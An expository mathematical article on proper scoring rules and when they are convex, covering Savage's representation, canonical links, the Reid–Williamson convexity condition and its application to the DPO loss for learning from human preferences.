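# Must proper losses be convex? Non-convex losses in learning from human preferences

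## What is a proper loss, and how does learning from preferences use one?

A loss function assigns a penalty to a prediction based on the outcome. A loss on predicted probabilities is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest possible average penalty. Statisticians also call such a loss a proper scoring rule, and the idea began in weather forecasting. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces it to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest, and to McCarthy, who stated the general condition in 1956. Machine learning uses the same losses to train models that output probabilities. Training adjusts the model until its average penalty on the data is low.

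The most familiar proper loss in machine learning is the logistic loss. It is also convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, so a training algorithm can approach its lowest value by always going downhill. Since 2023 developers have also used the logistic loss to train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. In ordinary supervised learning, properness has long been the theoretical justification for convex losses. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, argue that learning from preferences does not require convexity.

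### Convex functions

Draw the graph of a function, pick any two points on it and join them with a straight line. The function is convex if that line, the chord, never dips below the graph between the two points, wherever on the graph they lie. In symbols, for all inputs a and b and every λ between 0 and 1,

f(λa + (1 − λ)b) ≤ λf(a) + (1 − λ)f(b).

A concave function is a convex one turned upside down, and a straight line is both. The same definition of convexity applies to functions of many variables, where the graph is a surface and the chord joins two points on it.

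Convexity matters to optimisation because every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. The lecture notes *Convex Functions* give this as the reason convex problems are tractable. An algorithm that only steps downhill cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is higher than another one. A function can have this property without being convex, since a non-convex function may have many local minima or just one.

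### Proper and strictly proper losses

Take an event that either happens (outcome 1) or does not (outcome 0). Let η be the true probability that it happens and p the probability that the model predicts. A binary loss then consists of two functions of p: ℓ₁(p), the penalty if the outcome is 1, and ℓ₀(p), the penalty if the outcome is 0. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, call these the partial losses. The expected loss weighs each by its chance of coming due:

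R(η, p) = η ℓ₁(p) + (1 − η) ℓ₀(p).

The loss is proper if, for every η, the prediction p = η minimises R(η, p). It is strictly proper if no other prediction reaches the same minimum.

Log loss, with ℓ₁(p) = −log p and ℓ₀(p) = −log(1 − p), is strictly proper. Suppose the true probability is 0.7. A forecaster who predicts 0.7 incurs a loss of 0.357 when the event happens and 1.204 when it does not, for an average of 0.611. A forecaster who predicts 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.105 when the event happens and 2.303 when it does not, for an average of 0.765. The table gives the expected log loss, squared error (y − p)², and absolute error |y − p| for these and two other predictions, where y is the outcome.

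| Prediction when the true probability is 0.7 | Log loss | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.420 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.250 | 0.340 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.300 | 0.300 |

When the true chance of an outcome is 0.7, expected log loss and expected squared error are both lowest at a prediction of 0.7. Expected absolute error for a prediction p is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which falls all the way to p = 1, so a forecaster who knows the chance is 0.7 minimises it by predicting 1. Minimising absolute error therefore reveals which outcome is more likely, but not how likely it is. Buja and colleagues show that among the losses |y − p|ʳ with a positive exponent r, only r = 2 is proper.

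For log loss a derivative settles the matter for every η at once. The slope of the expected loss with respect to p is

−η/p + (1 − η)/(1 − p) = (p − η) / (p(1 − p)),

which is negative when p is below η, positive when p is above it, and zero only where they meet.

The word "strictly" excludes losses such as the error count, which is 1 if the prediction falls on the wrong side of 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With η = 0.7, every prediction above 0.5 has the same expected penalty, 0.3. The true value, 0.7, is among the minimisers, so the error count is proper, but minimising it does not distinguish 0.7 from 0.95.

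### Scores, links and composite losses

Few models output a probability directly. A logistic regression or a neural network computes a score v, which can be any real number, and a further function squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. That function is the inverse link q, and the link g undoes it, taking a probability back to a score. The usual inverse link is the sigmoid,

q(v) = σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)),

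whose link is the log-odds, g(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 0.7 corresponds to a score of 0.847, and a probability of 0.5 to a score of zero.

A composite loss is a proper loss applied to q(v), so it is a function of the score v. Putting the sigmoid into log loss gives the logistic loss, which is log(1 + e^(−v)) when the outcome is 1 and log(1 + e^v) when it is 0. The graph of log(1 + e^(−v)) is nearly a straight line of slope −1 far to the left, bends around v = 0, and flattens towards the axis on the right. Its slope always increases, so the function is convex.

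Changing the link preserves properness, provided that q is strictly increasing and its range includes the probabilities in question. The minimum of the expected loss moves to the score that corresponds to η. The shape of the curve around that minimum can change considerably, because a different link stretches some parts of the axis and compresses others. The canonical link always produces a convex curve, while other links may or may not.

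### A preference as a binary outcome

To collect preference data for a language model, developers take a prompt x, sample two answers y₁ and y₂ from the model and ask a person which is better. The binary outcome is 1 if the person prefers y₁ and 0 if the person prefers y₂. A model of preferences forecasts this outcome, so everything in the preceding paragraphs applies to it.

What remains is to say where the probability comes from. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the two rewards through

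P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If one option's reward is higher by 0.847, its chance is 70 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 100 to both does not change it.

The margin is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, the scores are rewards from a separate reward model. Developers usually fit this model to the preference data by minimizing log loss on the sigmoid of the margin. They then train the language model, by trial and error, to produce answers with high rewards.

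### The DPO loss in three steps

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which removes the separate reward model. DPO starts from the same goal as the older method and rewrites it so that only the language model is left in the formula.

The goal is the first step. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the language model under training, the policy, gives answer y to prompt x. Write π_ref for the reference model, the one from which training starts. The policy should earn a high reward without straying far from the reference model, so training maximises

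(average of r(x, y) over answers drawn from π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise, and the number β > 0 sets how much a departure costs. This problem has an exact solution. Flip the sign and divide by β, and the task becomes to minimise the average of

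log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β.

Now define a new distribution that tilts the reference model towards answers with high rewards:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The normalising term Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers y, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise equals KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

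As it stands the formula is of little practical use, because Z(x) runs over every text the model could produce. The second step is to read it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The reward of an answer is thus a log-ratio of policies plus another term, and we can compute only the log-ratio from the two models.

The third step puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and applies log loss. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. Replacing the unknown π\* by the policy under training, π_θ, with parameters θ, leaves the margin

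m = β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)),

where y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. The DPO loss is the average of −log σ(m), or equivalently of log(1 + e^(−m)), over the preference pairs.

An example with two possible answers shows the cancellation. Suppose the reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, β is 1, and the rewards are 0.847 and 0. Then Z is 0.5 × 2.333 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.667, and the best policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The two log-ratios are log(0.7/0.5) = 0.336 and log(0.3/0.5) = −0.511. Each is lower than its reward by log Z = 0.511, so log Z cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving 0.847, the difference in rewards.

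Cancelling Z(x) loses nothing useful. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt produce the same preference probabilities and the same best policy, so they can't be told apart using preference data. Z(x) cancels because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between rewards. It would stay in the loss if the preference model depended on the absolute level of the rewards.

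DPO's margin loss is φ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)). If a share η of people prefer y₁ to y₂, and m now stands for the score of y₁ minus that of y₂, the expected loss on the pair is η φ(m) + (1 − η) φ(−m). Because log loss is strictly proper, this is lowest where σ(m) = η. If annotators split 70–30, the best margin is therefore 0.847. Absolute error on the same sigmoid would give an expected loss of 0.7 − 0.4σ(m), which keeps falling as the margin grows, so training would push the model towards predicting that all annotators prefer y₁, when only 70% do.

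The slope of φ also determines how much each pair counts during training. Its size is σ(−m), which is 0.5 when the policy still equals the reference model and the margin m is zero, 0.98 at a margin of −4, and 0.02 at a margin of 4. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly therefore count most. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of the method without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

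### Four things that people call convex or concave

Much of the confusion about convexity in this field comes from not saying which variable a loss is convex in. The same loss can be convex in one variable but not in another, and four variables matter here.

The Bayes risk is the lowest expected loss attainable when the true probability is η. It is always concave in η. For any fixed prediction p, the expected loss η ℓ₁(p) + (1 − η) ℓ₀(p) is a straight line in η. The Bayes risk at each η is the value of the lowest line there, so its graph can only bend downwards. For log loss, the Bayes risk is the entropy, which rises from 0 at η = 0 to 0.693 at η = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at η = 1. Waghmare and Ziegel prove concavity for outcomes of any kind, and the result is undisputed. Zhou and colleagues' statement that "any proper loss is concave" makes sense if it refers to the Bayes risk, but it would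 be false of the other functions.

A proper loss may or may not be convex as a function of the predicted probability p. Log loss and squared error are convex. Boosting, a method that builds one strong classifier out of many weak ones, uses a loss that Buja and colleagues translate into a proper loss with ℓ₁(p) = √((1 − p)/p), which is not convex. Its values at p = 0.8, 0.9 and 1 are 0.5, 0.333 and 0, and the chord between the outer two points has the value 0.25 at p = 0.9, which is below the graph. A proper loss can be non-convex because properness requires only that the expected loss never rises as p approaches η and never falls as p moves away from it.

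Whether a partial loss is convex can change when it is written in terms of the score v instead of the probability, because the score depends on the link. Boosting's partial loss is not convex everywhere in the probability, but with boosting's own link, half the log-odds, it becomes e^(−v), which is convex everywhere. Squared error is convex in the probability but loses convexity when combined with the sigmoid. Its partial loss for outcome 1 is then (1 − σ(v))², which equals 0.995, 0.964 and 0.776 at scores of −6, −4 and −2. If it were convex, the middle value would be at most 0.885, the average of the other two. Both losses remain strictly proper in either form. In preference learning, the margin m takes the place of the score, so the corresponding question is whether φ is convex in m.

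Training adjusts the parameters θ, so the objective is a function of θ. If the score is linear in the parameters, as in logistic regression, a loss that is convex in the score is also convex in the parameters; MIT's *Nonlinear Optimization* (2024) lists this among the operations that preserve convexity. The same would hold for DPO if the policy were a table with one adjustable log-weight for each answer to each prompt, because the margin would then be linear in those weights. With a neural network, convexity in the parameters is not guaranteed. For example, in a model with two parameters and the score θ₁θ₂, the logistic loss is 0.018 at both (2, 2) and (−2, −2) but 0.693 at their midpoint, (0, 0), so it is not convex in the parameters.

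The dispute concerns the last two of these functions. The two questions are whether a loss for preference learning has to be convex in the margin, and how much this convexity still helps when the model is a neural network, which makes the training objective non-convex in the parameters anyway.

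## Why are proper losses said to be convex?

Proper losses are said to be convex because of a theorem about links, which are ways of turning probabilities into scores. Every strictly proper loss has a canonical link that makes the loss convex in the score. The theorem follows in a few lines from the statistician Leonard Savage's 1971 description of all proper losses.

### Savage's representation

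Write H(η) for the Bayes risk at the true probability η. By Savage's theorem, a loss is proper if and only if H is concave and, for every prediction p,

R(η, p) = H(p) + (η − p) H'(p).

The right-hand side is a straight line in η, the tangent to H at the point η = p.

For a fixed prediction p, the expected loss is a straight line in η that never passes below H. If the loss is proper, p is the best prediction when η = p, so the line meets H there and, where H is smooth, is its tangent. Conversely, if each line is the tangent at p to a concave H, it lies on or above H. Predicting p when the truth is η then gives an expected loss of at least H(η), and predicting η gives exactly H(η), so the loss is proper.

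A loss can have a concave Bayes risk without being proper. Absolute error is an example, with Bayes risk min(η, 1 − η). Its line for the prediction 0.7 falls from 0.7 at η = 0 to 0.3 at η = 1, and it touches H at η = 0.5 instead of η = 0.7.

The two ends of the tangent, at η = 1 and η = 0, are the partial losses:

ℓ₁(p) = H(p) + (1 − p) H'(p) and ℓ₀(p) = H(p) − p H'(p).

Any smooth concave curve therefore yields a proper loss. For H(η) = η(1 − η), the formulas give (1 − p)² and p², which is squared error. Buja and colleagues point out that this curve is the Gini index, a standard criterion for growing decision trees, and that the alternative criterion, entropy, is the Bayes risk of log loss. Where a concave curve has a corner, it has several tangents, and using any of them gives a proper loss.

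Savage's theorem has since been generalized. Waghmare and Ziegel credit McCarthy with the version for finitely many outcomes, Hendrickson and Buehler (1971) with an extension to probability densities on the real line, and Gneiting and Raftery (2007) with the complete version. All of these results concern the true and predicted distributions, not a score, so convexity in the score does not follow from them.

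### The weight function and the regret

Differentiating the partial losses gives

ℓ₁'(p) = −(1 − p) w(p) and ℓ₀'(p) = p w(p), where w(p) = −H''(p).

This w, called the weight function, is non-negative because H is concave. It determines the loss up to additive constants. If w is positive everywhere, the loss is strictly proper.

The name comes from a second way of building a proper loss. Someone who acts whenever the predicted probability exceeds a threshold c receives a penalty of c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss. As Buja and colleagues explain, every proper loss is a weighted sum of these penalties over all thresholds, with weight w(c) on threshold c. For squared error, w(c) is 2 everywhere. For log loss, it is 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at c = 0.5 and about 101 at c = 0.99, so log loss puts far more weight on thresholds near 0 or 1.

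The regret of a prediction is the expected loss in excess of the Bayes risk:

R(η, p) − H(η) = H(p) + (η − p) H'(p) − H(η).

On a graph, the regret is the vertical gap at η between the curve and its tangent at p. This gap is the Bregman divergence generated by the convex function −H. For log loss it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions, and for squared error it is (η − p)². If the true probability is 0.7 and the prediction is 0.9, the regret is 0.154 for log loss and 0.040 for squared error.

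The regret is always convex in η, since it is a straight line minus a concave function. But training changes p while η stays fixed, and the regret need not be convex in p.

### The canonical link

From the two derivatives above, the slope of the expected loss in p is (p − η) w(p). Replacing p by q(v) and applying the chain rule gives the slope in the score:

∂R/∂v = (q(v) − η) · w(q(v)) · q'(v).

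The first factor is the error of the prediction. The other two are positive for a strictly proper loss and a strictly increasing link, so the expected loss falls while the prediction is too low and rises once it is too high. Convexity requires more than this, because the slope must never decrease as v grows. Differentiating again gives

w(q(v)) q'(v)² + (q(v) − η) · d/dv [w(q(v)) q'(v)].

The first term is never negative, but the second can be, because q(v) − η can take either sign. The loss is not convex at a score where the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than the first.

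Buja and colleagues remove the second term by choosing the link so that w(q(v)) q'(v) is constant. Set the constant to 1. Since q'(v) = 1/g'(p), this means

g'(p) = w(p),

which defines the canonical link. The slope of the expected loss is now just q(v) − η, and the derivative of that slope is q'(v), which is never negative. The argument holds for every η, including 1 and 0, so both partial losses are convex. Reid and Williamson (2010), in *Composite Binary Losses*, state the result as a theorem: a proper loss combined with its canonical link is always convex.

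The link is usable only if the loss is strictly proper. If w were zero over some range of probabilities, g would be flat there, and every probability in that range would have the same score. Buja and colleagues show that the canonical link of a strictly proper loss is unique up to adding a constant and rescaling. They also prove that, conversely, any link is canonical for exactly one proper loss.

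DPO's loss has this canonical form. When the outcome is 1, its slope in the margin m is σ(m) − 1. The absolute value of this slope, σ(−m), is the weight that each preference pair receives in training. The slope of any canonical loss lies between −1 and 1, so the loss grows at most linearly. Boosting's loss e^(−v) is convex but grows exponentially, so its link can't be canonical. The canonical link is therefore sufficient for convexity but not necessary.

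Zellinger (2024), in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, uses another link that guarantees convexity. The task is to estimate how much likelier a data point is under one distribution than under another. Written as a function of the probability p, Zellinger's link has slope (1 − p) w(p) instead of w(p). It makes the partial loss for outcome 1 a straight line and the other partial loss convex. For log loss, the score is v = log p, which is always negative, and the partial losses are −v and −log(1 − e^v).

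### The dual reading

There is also a way to see the convexity without second derivatives. Define

C(v) = the maximum over p in [0, 1] of pv + H(p).

C is the convex conjugate of −H, the negative Bayes risk. For each p, the expression pv + H(p) is a straight line in v, and C(v) is the value of the highest line at v. C is therefore convex, because the maximum of a set of straight lines always is. The Bayes risk is concave for a similar reason, since it is the minimum of a set of lines.

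At an interior maximum the derivative in p is zero, so v = −H'(p). This is the canonical link, since the derivative of −H' is w. Substituting v for −H'(p) in the partial losses gives

ℓ₀ = H(p) + pv = C(v) and ℓ₁ = H(p) + pv − v = C(v) − v,

and the expected loss is C(v) − ηv. A convex function minus a straight line is convex. Reid and Williamson present this as an alternative view of canonical links. It also settles what to do with scores that correspond to no probability, a problem that arises with squared error.

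### Log loss and squared error worked through

For log loss, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Its derivative is H'(p) = log((1 − p)/p), so the canonical link is

g(p) = −H'(p) = log(p/(1 − p)),

the log-odds, and the inverse link is the sigmoid. The partial loss for outcome 0 is −log(1 − σ(v)) = log(1 + e^v). Subtracting v gives the one for outcome 1, log(1 + e^(−v)). Together they are the logistic loss. Its second derivative is σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), which is positive everywhere.

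We can check this with v = 0.847. The expression 0.847p + H(p) is largest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.593 + 0.611 = 1.204, the log loss of a forecaster who predicted 0.7 for an event that did not happen.

For squared error, H(p) = p(1 − p) and H'(p) = 1 − 2p, so the canonical link is g(p) = 2p − 1. This is a straight line, and it sends probabilities only to scores between −1 and 1. A model can output a score of 3, to which no probability corresponds. The conjugate supplies the answer. For v above 1, the expression pv + p(1 − p) keeps rising all the way to p = 1, and for v below −1 it is largest at p = 0. The inverse link is therefore (v + 1)/2 clipped to the interval [0, 1], and the loss for outcome 1 is

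- −v when v is below −1,
- (1 − v)²/4 when v is between −1 and 1,
- 0 when v is above 1.

The pieces join smoothly and the whole is convex. Clipping the prediction and then squaring the error gives a different loss, which is not convex. It equals 1 at every score below −1, so its graph is flat, then falls, then is flat again. The chord from v = −3 to v = 1 has a height of 0.5 at v = −1, where the graph has a height of 1. To stay convex, the loss has to keep rising in a straight line as the score decreases past the point where the predicted probability reaches zero.

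The table sets the two cases beside boosting's loss, which is not convex in the probability.

| | Log loss | Squared error | Boosting's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes risk H(p) | −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) | p(1 − p) | 2√(p(1 − p)) |
| Weight w(p) | 1/(p(1 − p)) | 2 | 1/(2(p(1 − p))^1.5) |
| Canonical link g(p) | log(p/(1 − p)) | 2p − 1 | (2p − 1)/√(p(1 − p)) |
| Loss for outcome 1 in the canonical score | log(1 + e^(−v)) | (1 − v)²/4 for v from −1 to 1 | √(1 + v²/4) − v/2 |

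Boosting's loss thus has at least two convex forms, the one in the table and the more familiar e^(−v).

### Matching losses

Computer scientists reached the same construction from the other side in the mid-1990s. They took the inverse link as given, under the name of transfer function, and looked for a loss to go with it. Their problem was a single artificial neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through q. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, proved that with a sigmoid and squared error the number of local minima can grow exponentially with the number of weights. Helmbold, Kivinen and Warmuth, in *Worst-case Loss Bounds for Single Neurons*, needed a loss without spurious minima, and used what they called the matching loss:

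L(y, q(v)) = the integral of q(z) − y from z = g(y) to z = v.

This is the area between the curve q and a horizontal line at height y. For a sigmoid and outcome 1, it is the area to the right of v between the curve and the line at height 1, which equals log(1 + e^(−v)). The derivative of the integral with respect to its upper limit is q(v) − y, the canonical slope with the outcome y in place of η. The second derivative in any direction of weight space is q'(v) times a square, so the total loss over any set of examples is convex in the weights.

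Helmbold and colleagues used convexity to prove a bound for gradient descent. On any sequence of examples, whatever their source, its total loss is at most twice that of any fixed weight vector u, plus 2(‖u‖X)²Z. Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, X is an upper bound on the length of the inputs, and Z is an upper bound on the slope of q, which is 1/4 for the sigmoid. They thought these bounds were unlikely to extend to networks with several layers. They also noted that no bounded transfer function matches squared error, which agrees with the straight-line tail that squared error needed above.

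Kivinen and Warmuth (1997), in *Relative Loss Bounds for Multidimensional Regression Problems*, extended matching losses to several outputs at once, including the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. In 2005, Buja and colleagues arrived at canonical links from statistics, where the term was already used for generalised linear models such as logistic regression. They wanted stable fitting. With a canonical link, two standard fitting algorithms, Newton's method and Fisher scoring, become the same. Reid and Williamson then identified the canonical link with the matching loss. More recently, *Agnostically Learning Single-Index Models using Omnipredictors* (2023) uses matching losses to make finding the model closest to the truth in Bregman divergence a convex problem.

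### Convex losses for other quantities

The canonical link changes the scale on which the model reports. Finocchiaro and Frongillo (2018), in *Convex Elicitation of Continuous Properties*, change the loss instead. They call any single number computed from a probability distribution, such as a mean or a ratio of two averages, a property. For a binary event, the property could be η itself. A loss elicits a property if reporting its true value, and nothing else, minimises the expected loss. They ask which properties a convex loss can elicit.

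Their answer is that a convex loss nearly always exists. They assume that the number of outcomes is finite, and that the property varies continuously with the distribution and is not constant over any open region of distributions. They also assume that there is a bounded function V(r, y) of the report r and the outcome y whose average is zero exactly when r is correct and positive when r is too high. For each outcome, V is assumed to be continuous in r, to have a finite and continuous derivative except at finitely many points, and to increase around any point where it is zero.

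Earlier work had established that multiplying V by any positive function λ(r) and integrating over r gives a loss that elicits the property. The loss is convex if λV increases with r for every outcome, and Finocchiaro and Frongillo prove that a suitable λ exists. For a binary event, V is r − y, which equals r or r − 1 depending on the outcome, and λ is the weight function. Their construction gives λ = 1/√(r(1 − r)). The products λV are then √(r/(1 − r)) and −√((1 − r)/r), which both increase with r, so the loss is convex in the probability itself, without a link. In an example with three outcomes, the most natural V gives a non-convex loss, and multiplying V by exp(2r² − r) makes the loss convex.

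The authors claim the result for "every elicitable real-valued property" in the abstract but for "essentially every" in the full paper, which fits the smoothness conditions better. They leave cases with infinitely many outcomes, or with reports made up of several numbers, to future work. If a developer has already fixed both the loss and the link, the result does not guarantee convexity, because the convex loss it supplies may be a different one.

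Similarly, the canonical link theorem guarantees only that a strictly proper loss is convex with its canonical link. With another link, the loss may not be convex. Squared error, for example, is convex with its canonical link but not with a sigmoid.

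## When is a proper loss not convex?

A strictly proper loss stops being convex in the score when its weight function w and its link g grow at very different rates. Reid and Williamson give the exact condition. If the link is smooth and strictly increasing, both partial losses are convex in the score if and only if

−1/p ≤ w'(p)/w(p) − g''(p)/g'(p) ≤ 1/(1 − p)

for every p between 0 and 1.

The ratio w'/w is the relative growth rate of the weight. If it is 5 at some p, raising p by 0.01 raises w by about 5 per cent. The ratio g''/g' is the relative growth rate of the link's slope g', which measures how widely the link spreads the probabilities near p along the score axis. The canonical link has g' = w, so the difference between the two ratios is zero, which always satisfies the condition. Other links can satisfy it too, because the condition allows any difference from −2 to 2 at p = 0.5,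 and from −1.11 to 10 at p = 0.9.

### Where the condition comes from

Define ρ(p) = w(p)/g'(p). The slope of the expected loss in the score was (q(v) − η) w(q(v)) q'(v). Since q'(v) = 1/g'(p) at p = q(v), this is (p − η)ρ(p). Setting η to 0 and then to 1 gives the slopes of the two partial losses:

pρ(p) for outcome 0, and −(1 − p)ρ(p) for outcome 1.

A smooth function is convex exactly when its slope never decreases. Because p rises with the score, both partial losses are convex exactly when pρ(p) never decreases as p grows and (1 − p)ρ(p) never increases. Taking logarithms and differentiating turns these two requirements into

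1/p + ρ'(p)/ρ(p) ≥ 0 and −1/(1 − p) + ρ'(p)/ρ(p) ≤ 0.

Since ρ'/ρ equals w'/w − g''/g', these are the two halves of the condition. The lower limit, −1/p, keeps the loss for outcome 0 convex, and the upper limit does the same for outcome 1.

To tell whether a loss is convex, we only need to check its partial losses. Reid and Williamson prove that if both are convex, then the expected loss for every η and the average loss over every finite data set are convex functions of the scores. The converse also holds.

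A loss that is both proper and convex must be strictly proper unless it is constant. Suppose ρ were zero at some probability. Because pρ(p) never decreases, it would be zero at every lower probability, and because (1 − p)ρ(p) never increases, it would be zero at every higher one. So ρ would be zero everywhere, and the loss would be constant. The error count is proper but neither strictly proper nor constant, so it cannot be convex.

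Zellinger has restated the condition in terms of density ratios. If r is the ratio, the corresponding difference of growth rates must lie between −1/r and 0. Zellinger's own link makes this difference 0, which is why one of the two partial losses in that construction is a straight line.

### Squared error with a sigmoid

The weight function of squared error is constant, so w'/w = 0. The link that goes with the sigmoid is the log-odds, with g'(p) = 1/(p(1 − p)) and g''(p)/g'(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 1/p. The condition becomes

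−1/p ≤ 1/p − 1/(1 − p) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

The left inequality simplifies to p ≤ 2/3 and the right one to p ≥ 1/3. The condition has to hold for every p, so squared error with a sigmoid is not convex.

Differentiating the loss directly gives the same answer. Write σ for σ(v), whose derivative is σ(1 − σ). For outcome 1 the loss is (1 − σ)², its slope is −2σ(1 − σ)², and its second derivative is

2σ(1 − σ)²(3σ − 1).

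This is negative when σ is below 1/3, which means the score is below −log 2 = −0.693. By symmetry, the loss for outcome 0, σ², is not convex at scores above 0.693. The table shows the loss for outcome 1, with the slope of the logistic loss for comparison.

| Score v | σ(v) | Slope of logistic loss | Slope of (1 − σ(v))² | Second derivative of (1 − σ(v))² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | −0.982 | −0.035 | −0.033 |
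| −2 | 0.119 | −0.881 | −0.185 | −0.119 |
| −0.693 | 0.333 | −0.667 | −0.296 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.500 | −0.250 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.881 | −0.119 | −0.025 | 0.041 |

The logistic loss is steepest where the model is most wrong. Squared error with a sigmoid is steepest at a score of −0.693 and nearly flat at −4, so an example the model gets badly wrong has little effect on training.

A loss can fail the condition even when it is a function of the probability itself. The link is then g(p) = p and g'' = 0, so the middle term of the condition reduces to w'/w. The spherical score is a strictly proper loss with ℓ₁(p) = −p/√(p² + (1 − p)²) and weight function (p² + (1 − p)²)^(−1.5). It satisfies the condition only for p between 0.36 and 0.64.

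Convexity in the probability matters when averaging the predictions of several models. *Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) shows that with a convex loss, adding more models of the same kind never raises the expected loss of the average prediction. Most smooth non-convex losses are convex where the prediction is roughly right and concave where it is wrong. With these losses, adding models to a large ensemble keeps improving it if the average converges to a good prediction, and keeps making it worse if the average converges to a bad one.

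### The Savage loss

In *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification* (2008), Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos designed a non-convex loss that levels off for badly misclassified points, so that outliers would count for less. The usual practice was to pick a convex margin loss φ, which determines both the Bayes risk and the link. They instead chose the Bayes risk and the link separately and derived φ from them. This works for any smooth concave Bayes risk H with H(p) = H(1 − p) and any link whose inverse q satisfies q(−v) = 1 − q(v).

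They took the Bayes risk of squared error, p(1 − p), and boosting's link, half the log-odds. The inverse link is then σ(2v), and the partial loss (1 − p)² becomes

φ(v) = (1 − σ(2v))² = 1/(1 + e^(2v))².

The Savage loss is squared error with a sigmoid, on a score scale half as wide. Halving a link g leaves g''/g' unchanged, so convexity fails at the same probabilities as it does for squared error with the ordinary sigmoid. The corresponding scores are halved, so the loss for outcome 1 is non-convex below a score of −0.347 instead of −0.693.

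Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos concluded that the emphasis on convex losses in machine learning is "misguided", because minimising the expected loss amounts to minimising a Bregman divergence that comes from a convex function, −H, whatever the shape of φ. But this guarantees that the divergence is convex only in η, not in the score v. For the Savage loss, the divergence is (σ(2v) − η)², which is not convex in v. Their argument shows that the minimum is in the right place, but not that an algorithm can find it as easily as with a convex loss.

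Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos (2015), in *A View of Margin Losses as Regularizers of Probability Estimates*, later related the behavior of such a loss at large positive and negative margins to what they call the binding function, β(v) = H'(q(v)). At large negative margins, φ(v) approaches β(v). For the logistic loss, β(v) is −v, which grows linearly as the margin becomes more negative. For boosting, it is e^(−v) − e^v, which grows exponentially. For the Savage loss, it is −tanh(v), which never exceeds 1. They also give a convexity condition in terms of q and β, which is essentially Reid and Williamson's upper limit. A margin loss needs only one limit because its loss for outcome 0 is φ(−v), the mirror image of its loss for outcome 1.

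### Which weight functions a convex loss can have

The exact condition concerns growth rates, but it also limits the size of the weight. Since pρ(p) never decreases, its value at any p above 1/2 is at least ρ(1/2)/2. Since (1 − p)ρ(p) never increases, its value there is at most ρ(1/2)/2. Together these give

1/(2p) ≤ ρ(p)/ρ(1/2) ≤ 1/(2(1 − p)) for p ≥ 1/2,

with both inequalities reversed for p ≤ 1/2. Reid and Williamson rescale the loss so that w(1/2) = 1, which turns this into a band of allowed weights for each link. For the log-odds link, the band at p ≥ 1/2 is

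1/(8p²(1 − p)) ≤ w(p) ≤ 1/(8p(1 − p)²).

| p | Lowest allowed weight | Highest allowed weight | Log loss | Boosting's loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.98 | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.54 | 13.9 | 2.78 | 4.63 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 12.8 | 1,263 | 25.3 | 127 | 1 |

With a sigmoid, the minimum weight that a convex loss must put on a threshold p goes to infinity as p approaches 0 or 1. Log loss and boosting's loss both put unlimited weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, but squared error does not.

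The table also shows that the band is looser than the exact condition. At p = 0.7, squared error is inside the band even though its convexity already fails at 0.667, and it stays inside up to p = 0.809. Reid and Williamson state that a loss is convex if and only if its weight stays in the band, but their proof shows only that staying in the band is necessary. It integrates the exact condition outwards from p = 1/2, and a function can stay within the integrated limits while changing too fast at some point. Suppose ρ is 1 up to p = 0.80, drops smoothly to 0.7 by p = 0.81 and stays there. It never leaves the band, but pρ(p) falls from 0.80 to 0.57, so the loss is not convex.

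The band matters most for smooth approximations of the error count. The error count puts all its weight on the threshold 1/2, so a good approximation should have a weight that peaks there and vanishes at 0 and 1. The lower limit implies that g'(p) is at most 2g'(1/2)·p·w(p) for p above 1/2. If w vanishes as p approaches 1, then so does g', and the link levels off at a finite score. Reid and Williamson conclude that no link defined on the whole real line can make such a loss convex.

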